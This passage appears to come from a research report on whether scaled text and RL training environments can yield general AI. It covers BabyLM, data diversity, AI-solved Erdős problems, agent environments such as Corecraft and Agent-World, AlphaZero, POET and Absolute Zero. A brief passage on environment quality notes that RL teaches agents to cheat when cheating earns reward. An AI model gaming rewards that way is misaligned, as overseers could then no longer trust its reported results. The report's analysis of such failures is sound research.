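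Demski's other main reply was that developers no longer rely on imitation alone. A model that only imitates text can do, at best, what people have written a lot about. If people rate its answers and training favours the better ones, the limit rises to what people can recognise as good. If a computer can check the answers, the limit rises again, to whatever can be tested.

RL on such problems partly answers the complaint about missing false starts, because the system produces its own and learns which ones to abandon. However, RL works best on problems with a clear test of success. Benson-Tilsen also points out that most training rewards short attempts at single tasks, whereas evolution selected brains based on how they performed over whole lifetimes. Training on short tasks may do little for the slow formation of new concepts.

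### BabyLM and learning from a child's share of words

Demski's third reply concerned the amount of text. Children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). If transformers need so much more because they memorise cases that a child would cover with one general rule, more text will not make them think like people.

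The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests whether better methods can close the gap. Entrants train models on fewer than 100 million words in one track and fewer than 10 million in another, and the organisers compare the models largely on grammar (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). The first challenge drew more than 30 submissions.

Demski changed his mind about transformers when he learned that some of these models had roughly matched GPT-2, which had trained on several billion words. The improvement came from architectural changes and repeating the same text more often. Benson-Tilsen asked what this proved, since GPT-2 is far worse than current models. Demski answered that his earlier view would have ruled out even that result, and that the teams had small budgets. He thought a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level with the amount of text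 a human encounters.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that submissions to the 100-million-word track beat the best methods of earlier years. Many teams presented the text in a carefully chosen order, but new architectures and training objectives worked better. The winners included a model that fills in many missing words at once instead of predicting the next one. Performance did not depend entirely on how much computation a team used, so some methods learned more from the same words.

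The third challenge also let small models learn from the feedback of larger ones, and *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* notes that this can produce high-quality models. These models are weaker evidence about learning from little data, because the larger model may have been trained on trillions of words. Children also learn from experienced teachers, but those teachers learned from a human amount of language themselves.

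BabyLM therefore supports Demski more on language than on general ability. A model can learn grammar from 100 million words because nearly every sentence gives examples of it. The same text can contain only a small part of the history, medicine and law that a large model has learned. Benson-Tilsen has said he would be very surprised if a system trained on less than ten times what a well-read adult has read performed like GPT-4, and the BabyLM models perform far below GPT-4.

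### Variety at a fixed amount of text

Several recent experiments kept the amount of training text fixed and changed its content to separate the effect of variety from that of size.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of diversity on a very small scale, using 63 training sets of 100,000 words each, drawn from different numbers of children. Models whose data came from more children were better at predicting new text. Prediction loss fell by about 0.09 bits per word with each doubling of the number of children, which is a drop of roughly 6 percent in perplexity. There was no clear improvement on the main grammar test. With 250,000 words, the estimated effect on grammar was larger but still uncertain.

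Data from more children may have improved prediction mainly by supplying the right vocabulary. The number of children accounted for 67 percent of the variation between training sets, while a measure of differences in word frequencies accounted for 93 percent. These are associations, and the study does not establish what caused the gain.

A second way to reduce variety is to repeat documents. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers fixed the total amount of high-quality text used to train a model and replaced more and more of the fresh text with repeats. The model's predictions became noticeably worse for computer code, medical writing and Wikipedia. How much worse varied by domain, so no single number of repeats is safe for every kind of text.

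That result seems to conflict with *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which compared German-language models trained on 100 billion tokens each. Some made one pass over varied web pages, while others made about 3.6 passes over a filtered set of 28 billion tokens, rich in educational content. The results favour the narrower set.

The two findings are compatible because the repeated text replaced different things. Repeating a good article loses information if it takes the place of a good new one, but may add some if it takes the place of an advertisement or a garbled product page. Developers can therefore benefit from filtering their text for quality first and then collecting as much distinct text of that quality as they can. Filtering doesn't necessarily reduce the range of problems the text covers, since a set of textbooks can cover more kinds of problem than a much larger set of advertisements.

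*Facts in Stats* (2025) examined why low diversity does harm, using made-up facts placed in sentence templates. The researchers took one component from a well-trained model, froze it inside a new model, and trained the rest on datasets that differed only in diversity. The new model learned faster on tests outside its training distribution, even when its own data had little diversity. This suggests that an ordinary model had not learned everything it could from the narrow data. Diversity may therefore help partly by making a good solution easier to reach through training, which bears on one of Ngo's two questions about environments.

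None of these experiments settles whether a general system needs varied text. They measure prediction, grammar or recall in fairly small models, and even the filtered German corpus covers many subjects. A more direct test would be to train large models on equal amounts of text from one, five and fifty fields, and compare how well they learn a field absent from all their training text.

### Erdős problems as a test of novelty

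Benson-Tilsen predicted in 2025 that AI systems would keep gaining skills without becoming much more creative. Although Demski was more optimistic, he had also found that the models of the time explained textbook mathematics well but made basic mistakes when he asked for something new. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got a plausible-looking one with a hidden logical error.

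Open problems in mathematics are a good test of these claims, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public list of them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but he later deleted the claim. The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics* reports that Bloom called it a "dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had only found solutions in existing papers.

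By February 2026, AI tools had helped to settle about 100 Erdős problems, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026). At first they did so mostly by searching the literature, but in at least two cases they produced an original proof. In May, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation", according to ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians*.

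Companies choose which successes to announce, so their announcements don't reveal how often their models fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addressed this by fixing the problems in advance. Bloom picked 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he judged especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access, and a library of mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

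GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra raised its total to five. The table covers all its attempts.

| Subject of the conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs that are nearly two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Primes that divide sums of pairs | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
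| Sets whose subsets have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Trees inside dense graphs | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Growth rates of graphs that avoid a pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The conjecture about sets concerns those in which every choice of members gives a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. When each number is double the one before, as it is here, the largest of *n* numbers is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n, and mathematicians had found sets in which it was only about 22 percent. Astra proved that it can fall below any fraction, however small, if the set is large enough.

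Astra's abilities were still uneven. It solved two of the conjectures on every attempt, but solved none of 56 others in 172 completed attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The scores may understate what models can do in ordinary mathematics, because a correct idea can be very laborious to write in Lean. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, notes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the 18-page disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

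More solutions followed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. That count includes solutions by anyone at any cost, so it is not comparable with the two Astra solved.

Demski's complaint about hidden errors therefore no longer applies to the best systems, at least when a computer checks the proof. The results also fit his expectation that combining existing knowledge would achieve a lot. Bloom attributed the unit-distance result to understanding published papers well enough to apply them in new ways.

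It is harder to judge whether any of the solutions contain deeply new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method, and that experts will need time to tell whether this has happened. Three of Astra's four proofs about primes appear to use distinct arguments, all of them elementary. Its proof about growth rates is the most difficult of the five, and mathematicians do not yet know how it relates to earlier work.

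The benchmark also supplies the statements to prove, and the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, finds discovering the right statements much harder than proving them. Benson-Tilsen's claim was mainly about forming new concepts, which a list of precise conjectures with a perfect checker tests only indirectly. Still, the five checked solutions were not in any existing text, which is evidence against the view that models trained on text can only repeat it.

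### How much of the credit belongs to text

These models learned from more than text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL), so the model's results can't show what predicting text would achieve by itself. To separate the two effects, researchers could test a pre-RL copy of the model on the same conjectures, with the same budget and tools. They would also need to know how much new mathematics the RL training included.

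Pre-training on text probably gave RL a starting point that it could not have found on its own. RL can strengthen a successful attempt only after the system has made one. Suppose a proof is 200 characters long and each character is one of 50 symbols. A system that typed at random would produce it about once in 10^340 tries, so in practice it would never receive a reward. If pre-training on text raises the chance to one in a hundred, a few thousand tries yield dozens of successes to learn from. AlphaZero could start without human games because even random play in chess sometimes ends in a win.

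## What happens when language-model agents train in many environments

Pre-training can teach a language model what a refund is, but it gives the model no practice at processing one. Developers provide that practice through RL in simulated workplaces, where the model acts as an *agent* that uses software tools to carry out tasks. Researchers have built thousands of these environments since 2025, and several groups have tested whether training in more of them makes agents more general. All the agents started as language models already pre-trained on a great deal of text, so the experiments show what environments add to pre-training, not what they could achieve without it.

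### One training step in a simulated shop

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe an environment that simulates the support desk of a fictional online shop for computer parts. They work for Surge AI, which sells training environments to AI companies. Corecraft's database holds over 2,500 records of customers, orders, products, warranties and company policies, and the agent has 23 tools for searching and changing them. The simulation also includes realistic flaws, such as a search tool that returns at most ten results without indicating that there are more.

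Suppose a customer writes that her computer has kept shutting down since she fitted a new graphics card. The agent looks up her order, runs a compatibility check, finds that her power supply is too weak for the card, searches for a stronger one and writes a reply. An expert has written a checklist for this task, which requires the reply to identify the fault, recommend a part that fits, give the correct price and explain how to return the old part. A second language model compares the reply with the checklist, and the reward is the share of items that the reply satisfies.

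The agent attempts the task 16 times, each time in its own copy of the shop. Suppose 12 attempts satisfy two items and earn 0.5 each, while the other four satisfy all the items and earn 1 each, making the average reward 0.625. The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization*, compares each attempt's reward with that average. It adjusts the model's weights so that the words and tool calls in the four successful attempts become more likely and those in the other 12 become less likely. If the agent ran the compatibility check before searching for parts in the successful attempts, it will do so a little more often, although nobody told it to.

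If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, none is better than average, so the agent learns nothing from the task. A task is therefore useful only if the agent does better on some attempts than on others.

### What one shop taught

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, on one pass through 1,000 Corecraft tasks. They then tested it on 150 held-out tasks in the same shop and on several outside benchmarks. A model passes a Corecraft task only if its reply satisfies every item on the task's checklist.

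| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| τ²-Bench Retail: customer service for another shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon: long tasks in 32 software applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, simple calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |

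The Toolathlon result is the most surprising, because its tasks include managing servers and marking coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. The score rose by 36 percent in relative terms, compared with 45 percent in the shop. The model solved 19 of the 108 tasks in all three test runs, up from 10.

The model may have picked up working habits rather than knowledge. On Toolathlon it took about 33 turns per task after training, up from 28, which suggests it checked more and gave up later. In Corecraft, agents can fail tasks because they lack such habits. One task required GPT-5.2 to find all of a product's orders in November. It received exactly ten results, which went back only to the 18th, and treated the list as complete. An agent that learns to ask for the next page can use that habit in almost any application.

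So training in one realistic environment can improve an agent's work in very different ones. But Mehta and colleagues trained only one model and did not compare Corecraft with the same amount of training in other environments. They credit the transfer to realistic workflows, varied tasks and expert checklists, but did not remove any of these to see whether the gain disappeared.

### More domains with the same number of tasks

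In *ScaleEnv*, Tu, Hao and colleagues (2026) had language models write 16 environments from scratch, in domains such as wedding planning, pet care, job seeking and stock trading. Each environment has 20 to 80 tools. A program rewards the agent by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. Prices and dates must match exactly, but free text only needs to have the right meaning.

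They used these environments to train two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and tested them on businesses outside the training set. τ²-Bench has a shop, an airline and a phone company, and VitaBench has food delivery, in-store services, online travel and tasks that combine them. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved on all seven tests. Its success rate rose from 38.4 to 50.9 percent in the τ²-Bench shop and from 9.8 to 15.0 percent on average in VitaBench. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, improved on six tests and stayed at 48 percent on the airline test.

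To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2, 4, 8 and 16 domains, keeping the total at 1,024 tasks. The chance of solving a test task at least once in four attempts rose with each increase in the number of domains. They also varied the number of domains and the number of tasks per domain separately. The table shows the average success rate on VitaBench, in percent.

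| Tasks per domain | Four domains | Eight domains | Sixteen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.2 | 13.8 | 13.9 |
| 32 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 14.6 |
| 64 | 12.1 | 14.4 | 14.5 |

With 256 tasks in total, the model scored 12.1 percent after training on four domains, 14.1 after eight and 13.9 after 16. Going from four domains to eight therefore helped, even with no extra tasks, but going to 16 did not help further. When Tu and colleagues repeated their main training run with three random seeds, the VitaBench average ranged from 15.0 to 16.1, so the differences between eight and 16 domains could easily be noise. They conclude that performance had not levelled off at 16 domains, but that is true only of the score that allows four attempts.

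Even a few domains went a long way. Two different sets of four domains, each with 1,024 tasks, gave averages of 13.8 and 13.3 percent, or roughly three-quarters of the gain from all 16. (Tu and colleagues describe the two sets as non-overlapping, but both include job seeking.)

The quality of the environments mattered at least as much as their number. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues left out the stage that runs each task to make sure it works. Some tasks were then impossible, such as refunding an order that did not exist. The average gain on τ²-Bench fell from 8.4 points to 2.4.

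### From 16 environments to 2,000

Other groups have built far more environments. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 30,000 software functions and grouped those with similar inputs into over 1,000 domains, each with its own database. Qwen3 models were then trained to imitate records of successful work in these domains, rather than learn by trial and error. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments for RL, in areas such as shopping, finance and travel. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, used an agent to search the web for real data and build databases and tools around it, producing 1,978 environments.

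All these methods have versions based on Qwen3-8B or a model of the same size, and all have scores on τ²-Bench. The table shows each method's average score across the benchmark's retail, airline and telecom domains.

| Training | Environments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 16 | 30.1% | 38.5% |
| *Agent World Model* | 1,000 | 26.2% | 34.4% |
| Fang and colleagues | over 1,000 | 31.7% | 49.4% |
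| *Agent-World* | 1,978 | 26.2% | 54.6% |

The figures for *Agent World Model* come from *Agent-World*, which prints an average of 61.8 percent for its own model. That average is higher than the model's three separate scores imply. The untrained model's score differs by more than five points between research groups, so small differences in the table mean little.

Still, 1,000 environments in one project raised the score by about as much as 16 did in another. Imitation may account for much of the two larger gains. Fang and colleagues trained only by imitation, and *Agent-World* first trained its models on 40,000 examples from a stronger model. Fang and colleagues did not vary the number of domains, so they can't show that 1,000 worked better than 100 would have.

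*Agent-World* varied the number of environments, using 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent. Most of the improvement came before 500 environments, and later additions helped less and less. About half of the gain came from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7 to 47 percent. The number of tasks may have grown with the number of environments. If so, the results don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, whereas Tu and colleagues' experiment does.

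### How far the skills carried over

The report on *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a comparison that seems to count against narrow training. DeepSeek generated 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. In one task, the agent plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel or restaurant, and its meal budget depends on the price of the second night's hotel. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

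RL on these tasks alone, which include planning imaginary trips, substantially improved an early version of the model on three benchmarks: τ²-Bench, which tests customer service, and MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which use real software. Another version had RL only in coding and web-search environments, and it did no better on these benchmarks than the model without RL.

This result looks inconsistent with Corecraft, where training in one environment was enough to improve performance elsewhere, but similarity between the training and test environments could explain both. Corecraft and DeepSeek's synthetic environments have the same format as τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses special-purpose tools to read and change records. Programming tasks have a different format. DeepSeek's researchers did not vary the number of synthetic environments, so a few with the right format might have worked as well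 as 1,827.

The detailed MCP-Mark results for *Agent-World* also suggest that format matters. The environments in *Agent-World* consist of records and files that an agent handles with tools. The table shows success rates for the 14-billion-weight model.

| Software in the test | Qwen3-14B before training | After *Agent-World* training |
|---|---|---|
| Postgres, a database | 9.5% | 38.1% |
| File system | 3.3% | 16.6% |
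| GitHub, for sharing code | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Notion, for notes and documents | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Web browser | 0.0% | 4.0% |

After training in nearly 2,000 environments, the model was much better with databases and files but still failed almost all other tasks. The researchers report that it also improved on other benchmarks for programming and web research, so the benefits extended beyond one format.

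Similarity between training and testing is also a problem in Fang and colleagues' study. They noticed that the code they generated for some domains of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, closely matched the benchmark's official code. Their 8-billion-parameter model gained 18 points on τ²-Bench but only 1.5 on ACEBench, a broader test of function calling, although a larger model gained 8.5 on ACEBench.

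Tu and colleagues tried to rule out such overlap by mapping the descriptions of all their tools. The tools of the test businesses formed separate clusters from those used in training. But the map compares descriptions by subject, and tasks on different subjects can involve the same steps. For example, an agent can book either a flight or a vet appointment by finding a record, checking a condition and changing an entry.

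An agent trained on only one format can fail when the format changes slightly. Tu and colleagues also tested Simia, a rival method in which a language model imitates the environment's responses. Simia raised Qwen3-8B's average on τ²-Bench from 30.1 to 36.3 percent but cut its average on VitaBench from 9.8 percent to less than 1. In Simia's training the customer always ended the conversation, while in VitaBench the agent has to decide when to stop, and the Simia agent kept repeating itself. This account comes from competitors, but the failure is too large to be an ordinary difference in testing.

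### New rules or more tasks

Simia's failure fits the view of Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026). In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, they argue that agents will become general by training under different rules, and that more tasks under the same rules mostly improve an agent's performance in the world it was trained in.

They define a task as a goal with its constraints, its starting conditions and a test of success. An environment is the rules under which the agent pursues that goal, including which actions it can take, how the world responds, what the agent sees and what feedback it gets. A new customer with a new complaint is therefore a new task for the Corecraft agent. If refunds began to require a manager's approval, the same shop would become a new environment. Reorganizing the shop's database would not change the environment if the agent's actions still had the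 same visible results.

Zhang and colleagues measure how much two environments, E and E′, differ from the agent's point of view:

d(E, E′) = the largest value, over all policies π, of D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

A policy π is a way of choosing actions. The record z contains everything the agent sees, does and receives as feedback over a fixed number of steps, and P gives the probability of each possible record. D is any measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The formula uses the policy that reveals the largest difference because an agent that never tries to issue a refund would not encounter the new approval rule.

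They also explain why a good average can hide a failure to adapt. Suppose an agent scores 60 in its training environment, 90 in a second one and 30 in a third. Its average in the two new environments is also 60, so it seems to have lost nothing. They propose measuring the average size of the change regardless of direction, which here is 30 points. They show that training on one set of rules can leave such a gap, but not that training on many sets will close it. Their paper is a position paper, so it relies on other people's experiments.

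The distinction is useful because projects that advertise diversity often add only tasks. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 programming tasks, produced partly by planting bugs in existing software. The code and the bug vary between tasks, but the agent always works on code and the computer always checks the result by running it. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, these are mostly new tasks under familiar rules.

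Tu and colleagues' results partly support the position, since adding domains helped more than adding tasks to old ones. So do the results from Banyan, where only new recipe shapes clearly improved agents' performance on their first tasks after they had moved on to others. However, a new domain brings new subject matter as well as new tools, and Tu and colleagues did not separate the two. They could do so by training one agent in 16 shops with the same tools but different products, and another in 16 shops with the same products but different rules. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the second agent should do better in a shop whose rules are new to both.

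Their definition of a new environment is also too easy to satisfy. Wedding planning and pet care count as distinct under the formula because they have different tools, but an agent may need only one method for both. A thousand such environments could add as little as the ten-thousandth level of CoinRun, which looks different but requires no new plan. A better measure of variety would be whether the agent's old method still works in the new environment.

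Zhang and colleagues accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent whose rules will never change, such as one that works only in one company's software. They also discuss the objection that developers should improve existing environments before building more. Tu and colleagues' experiment with unchecked tasks is good evidence for that objection, because broken environments removed about 70 percent of the benefit.

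### Whether environments hold the field back

In 2020, Gwern objected to Ngo that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a simulator. Gwern added that agents that struggled with the standard set of 57 Atari games did not need another 500, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 without going through all of its collected text even once. Gwern doubted that many researchers would say they had mastered every existing environment and run out of work.

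Ngo conceded that the case for environments being a bottleneck was much weaker for the present than for the coming decades. But he thought the right test was whether some other environment would have brought the same methods much closer to general intelligence, not whether they were progressing on existing games. Researchers could lack such an environment while still having plenty of unsolved games.

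By 2025 companies were acting as if good environments were scarce. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Start-ups such as Mechanize were hiring engineers to build environments. Companies were also using more computation for RL. DeepSeek reported that its RL budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 10 percent of the cost of pre-training.

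This spending suggests that Gwern's objection, which was reasonable in 2020, no longer describes the whole field. It doesn't show that Ngo was right about general intelligence, since a company may buy a simulated accounting office simply because it wants to sell an agent that does accounts. DeepSeek also found that its model kept improving as it spent more on RL, so computing power was still a limit.

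Environments themselves are not scarce. Tu and colleagues used about 325,000 language-model tokens, counting input and output, to create a domain and about 42,000 to add a task. Either costs a few dollars at most. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another automated way to produce variety, CLI-Gym, in which agents deliberately break a computer system to create repair tasks.

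Developers can have many cheap environments and still be short of good ones, because environments they can trust are harder to find. If an agent can earn the reward by cheating, RL will teach it to cheat. In the process described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), one agent builds a task, tests it and removes any clues to the solution. Several others then attempt the task, and another checks their attempts for factual errors, unfair checks and ways to cheat.

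### Buying skills one at a time

In a December 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel took the trade in environments as a sign that the central problem, getting AI systems to learn on the job as people do, remained unsolved. Companies were paying for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in a spreadsheet, although people don't need to rehearse with every program they might ever use. Patel argued that this preparation was pointless if AI systems would soon learn on the job, and that if they would not, general AI was further away than many in the industry claimed.

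Patel's best example was a conversation between an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist's work included examining slides to decide whether a dot was a particular kind of immune cell or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a standard problem for neural networks. Patel thought this missed the point, because a human assistant can learn such a task in one laboratory without anyone building a special training process. A job contains many small tasks like this, and they differ between workplaces and from day to day.

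DeepSeek's recent practice fits his description. Employees report failures by *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, and an automated system recreates the circumstances of each one as an environment for further training, whereas a human employee would usually only need to be told about the mistake.

Others, including Mechanize in July 2025, think that enough separate skills could add up to a general ability to learn. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the answer. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model separately for each job. GPT-3 learned from much broader text and could pick up many new tasks from a few examples. Mechanize expected RL to change similarly once it covered thousands of varied environments. It estimated that this would take tasks amounting to about 10,000 years of human work, compared with about six years for the mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek's R1 model.

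The experiments with small networks show that this can happen in principle. Kirsch's transformer memorised a small collection of tasks but learned a general procedure from a large one. An observer who had seen only the results from smaller collections might have concluded that developers would have to add every skill separately. We therefore can't infer from companies' spending on particular skills whether a general learner is far away, because spending would look similar just before such a change.

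Still, the results from ScaleEnv and *Agent-World* show no sign of a sudden change, and their gains shrink as the number of environments grows. These studies measured whether an agent succeeded at a task, not whether it improved as it gained experience in a new environment, so they could have missed a growing ability to learn. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 would support Mechanize's view more strongly if training in many environments caused it.

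Patel's dilemma also overlooks that a company might teach its models common skills, such as using spreadsheets, even if they could learn fairly well on the job. Training one model once is cheaper than having a million copies learn separately. Airlines likewise train pilots in simulators even though pilots can learn from experience. Spending on this training is therefore weak evidence that models can't learn on the job.

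The biologist's slides are a better test, because the task is too specific to one laboratory for anyone to sell an environment for it. If an agent trained in thousands of other workplaces could learn to read the slides from a few days of corrections by the laboratory's staff, and still read them correctly a month later, that would be good evidence that its separate skills had combined into a more general ability.

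## Which ways of collecting problems could be adequate

Developers have no agreed way to tell whether a process for collecting problems could train a general-purpose system. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* calls for laws that would relate environments to the capabilities they produce, but the field still lacks them. The evidence from theory, games and language models nevertheless suggests six tests:

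- *Coverage of different structures.* An agent's existing method should often fail on a new problem, as a maze-solver's would on a card game.
- *Supply of new problems.* The process should keep producing useful problems after the agent has mastered the old ones.
- *Rising difficulty.* Problems should get harder as the agent improves, without becoming impossible for it.
- *Trustworthy feedback.* An agent should get a high score only by solving the problem.
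- *Long tasks.* Some early decisions should have effects that appear only after days or months.
- *Independent held-out families.* The trained system should do well on problem families that other people designed without seeing the corpus.

*Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to improve training environments, including diversity, adaptive difficulty, longer tasks and reliable feedback. The requirement for endless new problems comes from research on open-ended evolution. The requirement for independent held-out families and the use of all six tests together are this report's proposals, not established criteria. Independence matters because people who build both the training and the test problems tend to put the same assumptions into both.

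The table applies the tests to six processes as developers had used them by late 2026. A *learned simulator* is a neural network that generates a world, image by image, as an agent acts in it. The ratings are judgements and could change as the methods improve.

| Process | Coverage | Supply | Rising difficulty | Feedback | Long tasks | Independent held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
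| Scraped text | very wide | large but finite | unplanned | exact about the next word, not about truth | shows results of long work, little of the process | good results, with help from RL |
| Expert-built environments | moderate | slow and costly | experts set it | good if experts check it | mostly short | some transfer |
| Self-play in a fixed game | one set of rules | endless | automatic | perfect | one game | none |
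| Automatic invention of problems | depends on the format | stalls in long runs | automatic at first | good where a computer can check | rare | gains in mathematics and coding |
| Learned simulators | wide in appearance | endless | possible | weak | minutes | barely tested |
| Experience from deployment | as wide as the system's uses | lasts as long as people use it | follows users' demands | slow or biased | months, in principle | barely tested |

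### AlphaZero and its copies

DeepMind's AlphaZero began with the rules of a game and a network with random weights. It played against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations before each move. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. A better network made the next search stronger, and because AlphaZero played against itself, its opponent improved as fast as it did.

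In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind reported that AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours. It then won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

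The same design also mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained on a million games of chess would learn only about chess.

Self-play can leave gaps in a program's skill even within one game. The Go program KataGo, which learned in a similar way, plays far better than any person. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat it, which won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to recognise the threat. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, later used the same trick to beat a leading program in 14 games out of 15. KataGo had not learned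 to defend against this attack despite playing millions of games against steadily stronger copies of itself.

### POET and worlds that change with the agent

A process that changes the world as well as the opponent can supply new kinds of problem. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested this with a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. POET starts with one easy course and one agent. When the agent does well, the program copies the course and changes it slightly, for example by widening a gap or raising a tree stump. It discards the new course if every agent scores too low on it or any agent scores too high. Otherwise, a copy of the agent that scores best on the new course starts training there.

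Agents also move between existing courses. One robot learned to shuffle over flat ground without standing up properly. Its descendant had to stand up to get over the stumps on another course, and it did better than the original when it returned to the flat one. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained directly on some of the hardest courses could not solve them. This is a small example of the favourable paths in Ngo's argument, because the useful route to a hard course could pass through other courses without anyone planning it.

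POET is limited because it can describe courses only in terms of rough ground, gaps and stumps. *AI-GAs* acknowledges that POET could never produce a door, a swimming world or a game of chess. *Enhanced POET* (2020) used a small network to draw much more varied terrain, though every course was still for a walking robot. It also introduced a better test of whether a course is new, which ranks all the agents by their performance on the course and compares that ranking with their rankings on other courses. If different agents do best, the new course probably requires different skills. The original POET stopped producing new solvable courses about a third of the way through a long run, while the enhanced version was still finding them at the end.

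### What should an environment generator aim for?

Jeff Clune, who worked on POET, proposed a much larger version in *AI-GAs*. An *AI-generating algorithm* would produce general AI automatically by searching for network designs, searching for learning algorithms, and generating training environments. Clune calls these the three pillars and considers the third the hardest and least studied.

One obstacle is finding a way to describe every possible learning environment. Clune calls such a scheme "Darwin Complete". His group experimented with networks that generate training data for other networks. One generator produced images that looked like nonsense to people, but a network trained on them learned to read handwritten digits four times as fast as a network trained on real digits. In principle these generators could create whole virtual worlds, but Clune warns that the space of possibilities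 may be too large to search.

The other obstacle is deciding which environments to reward. Clune tentatively suggested rewarding a new environment if agents trained in earlier ones learn it faster than beginners do and still have something to learn there. This would rule out a game of guessing random numbers, where earlier experience doesn't help, and a familiar maze, where there is nothing left to learn. Clune offered this as an idea for others to test, and he did not know how to make sure the environments would be relevant to our world.

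*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system that addresses both difficulties. The system uses a language model to write environments as computer code, which can express far more than POET's list of obstacles. Another model then keeps the tasks it judges new, interesting and learnable. That judgement ultimately comes from human text, so the system still depends on human ideas of what is worth learning.

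### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model set itself programming problems. The model writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program reverses a word and adds its length, so that "cat" becomes "tac3". The model then practises three kinds of problem:

- predict the output from the program and the input "cat";
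- find an input that makes the program produce "tac3";
- write the program after seeing examples such as "cat" to "tac3" and "door" to "rood4".

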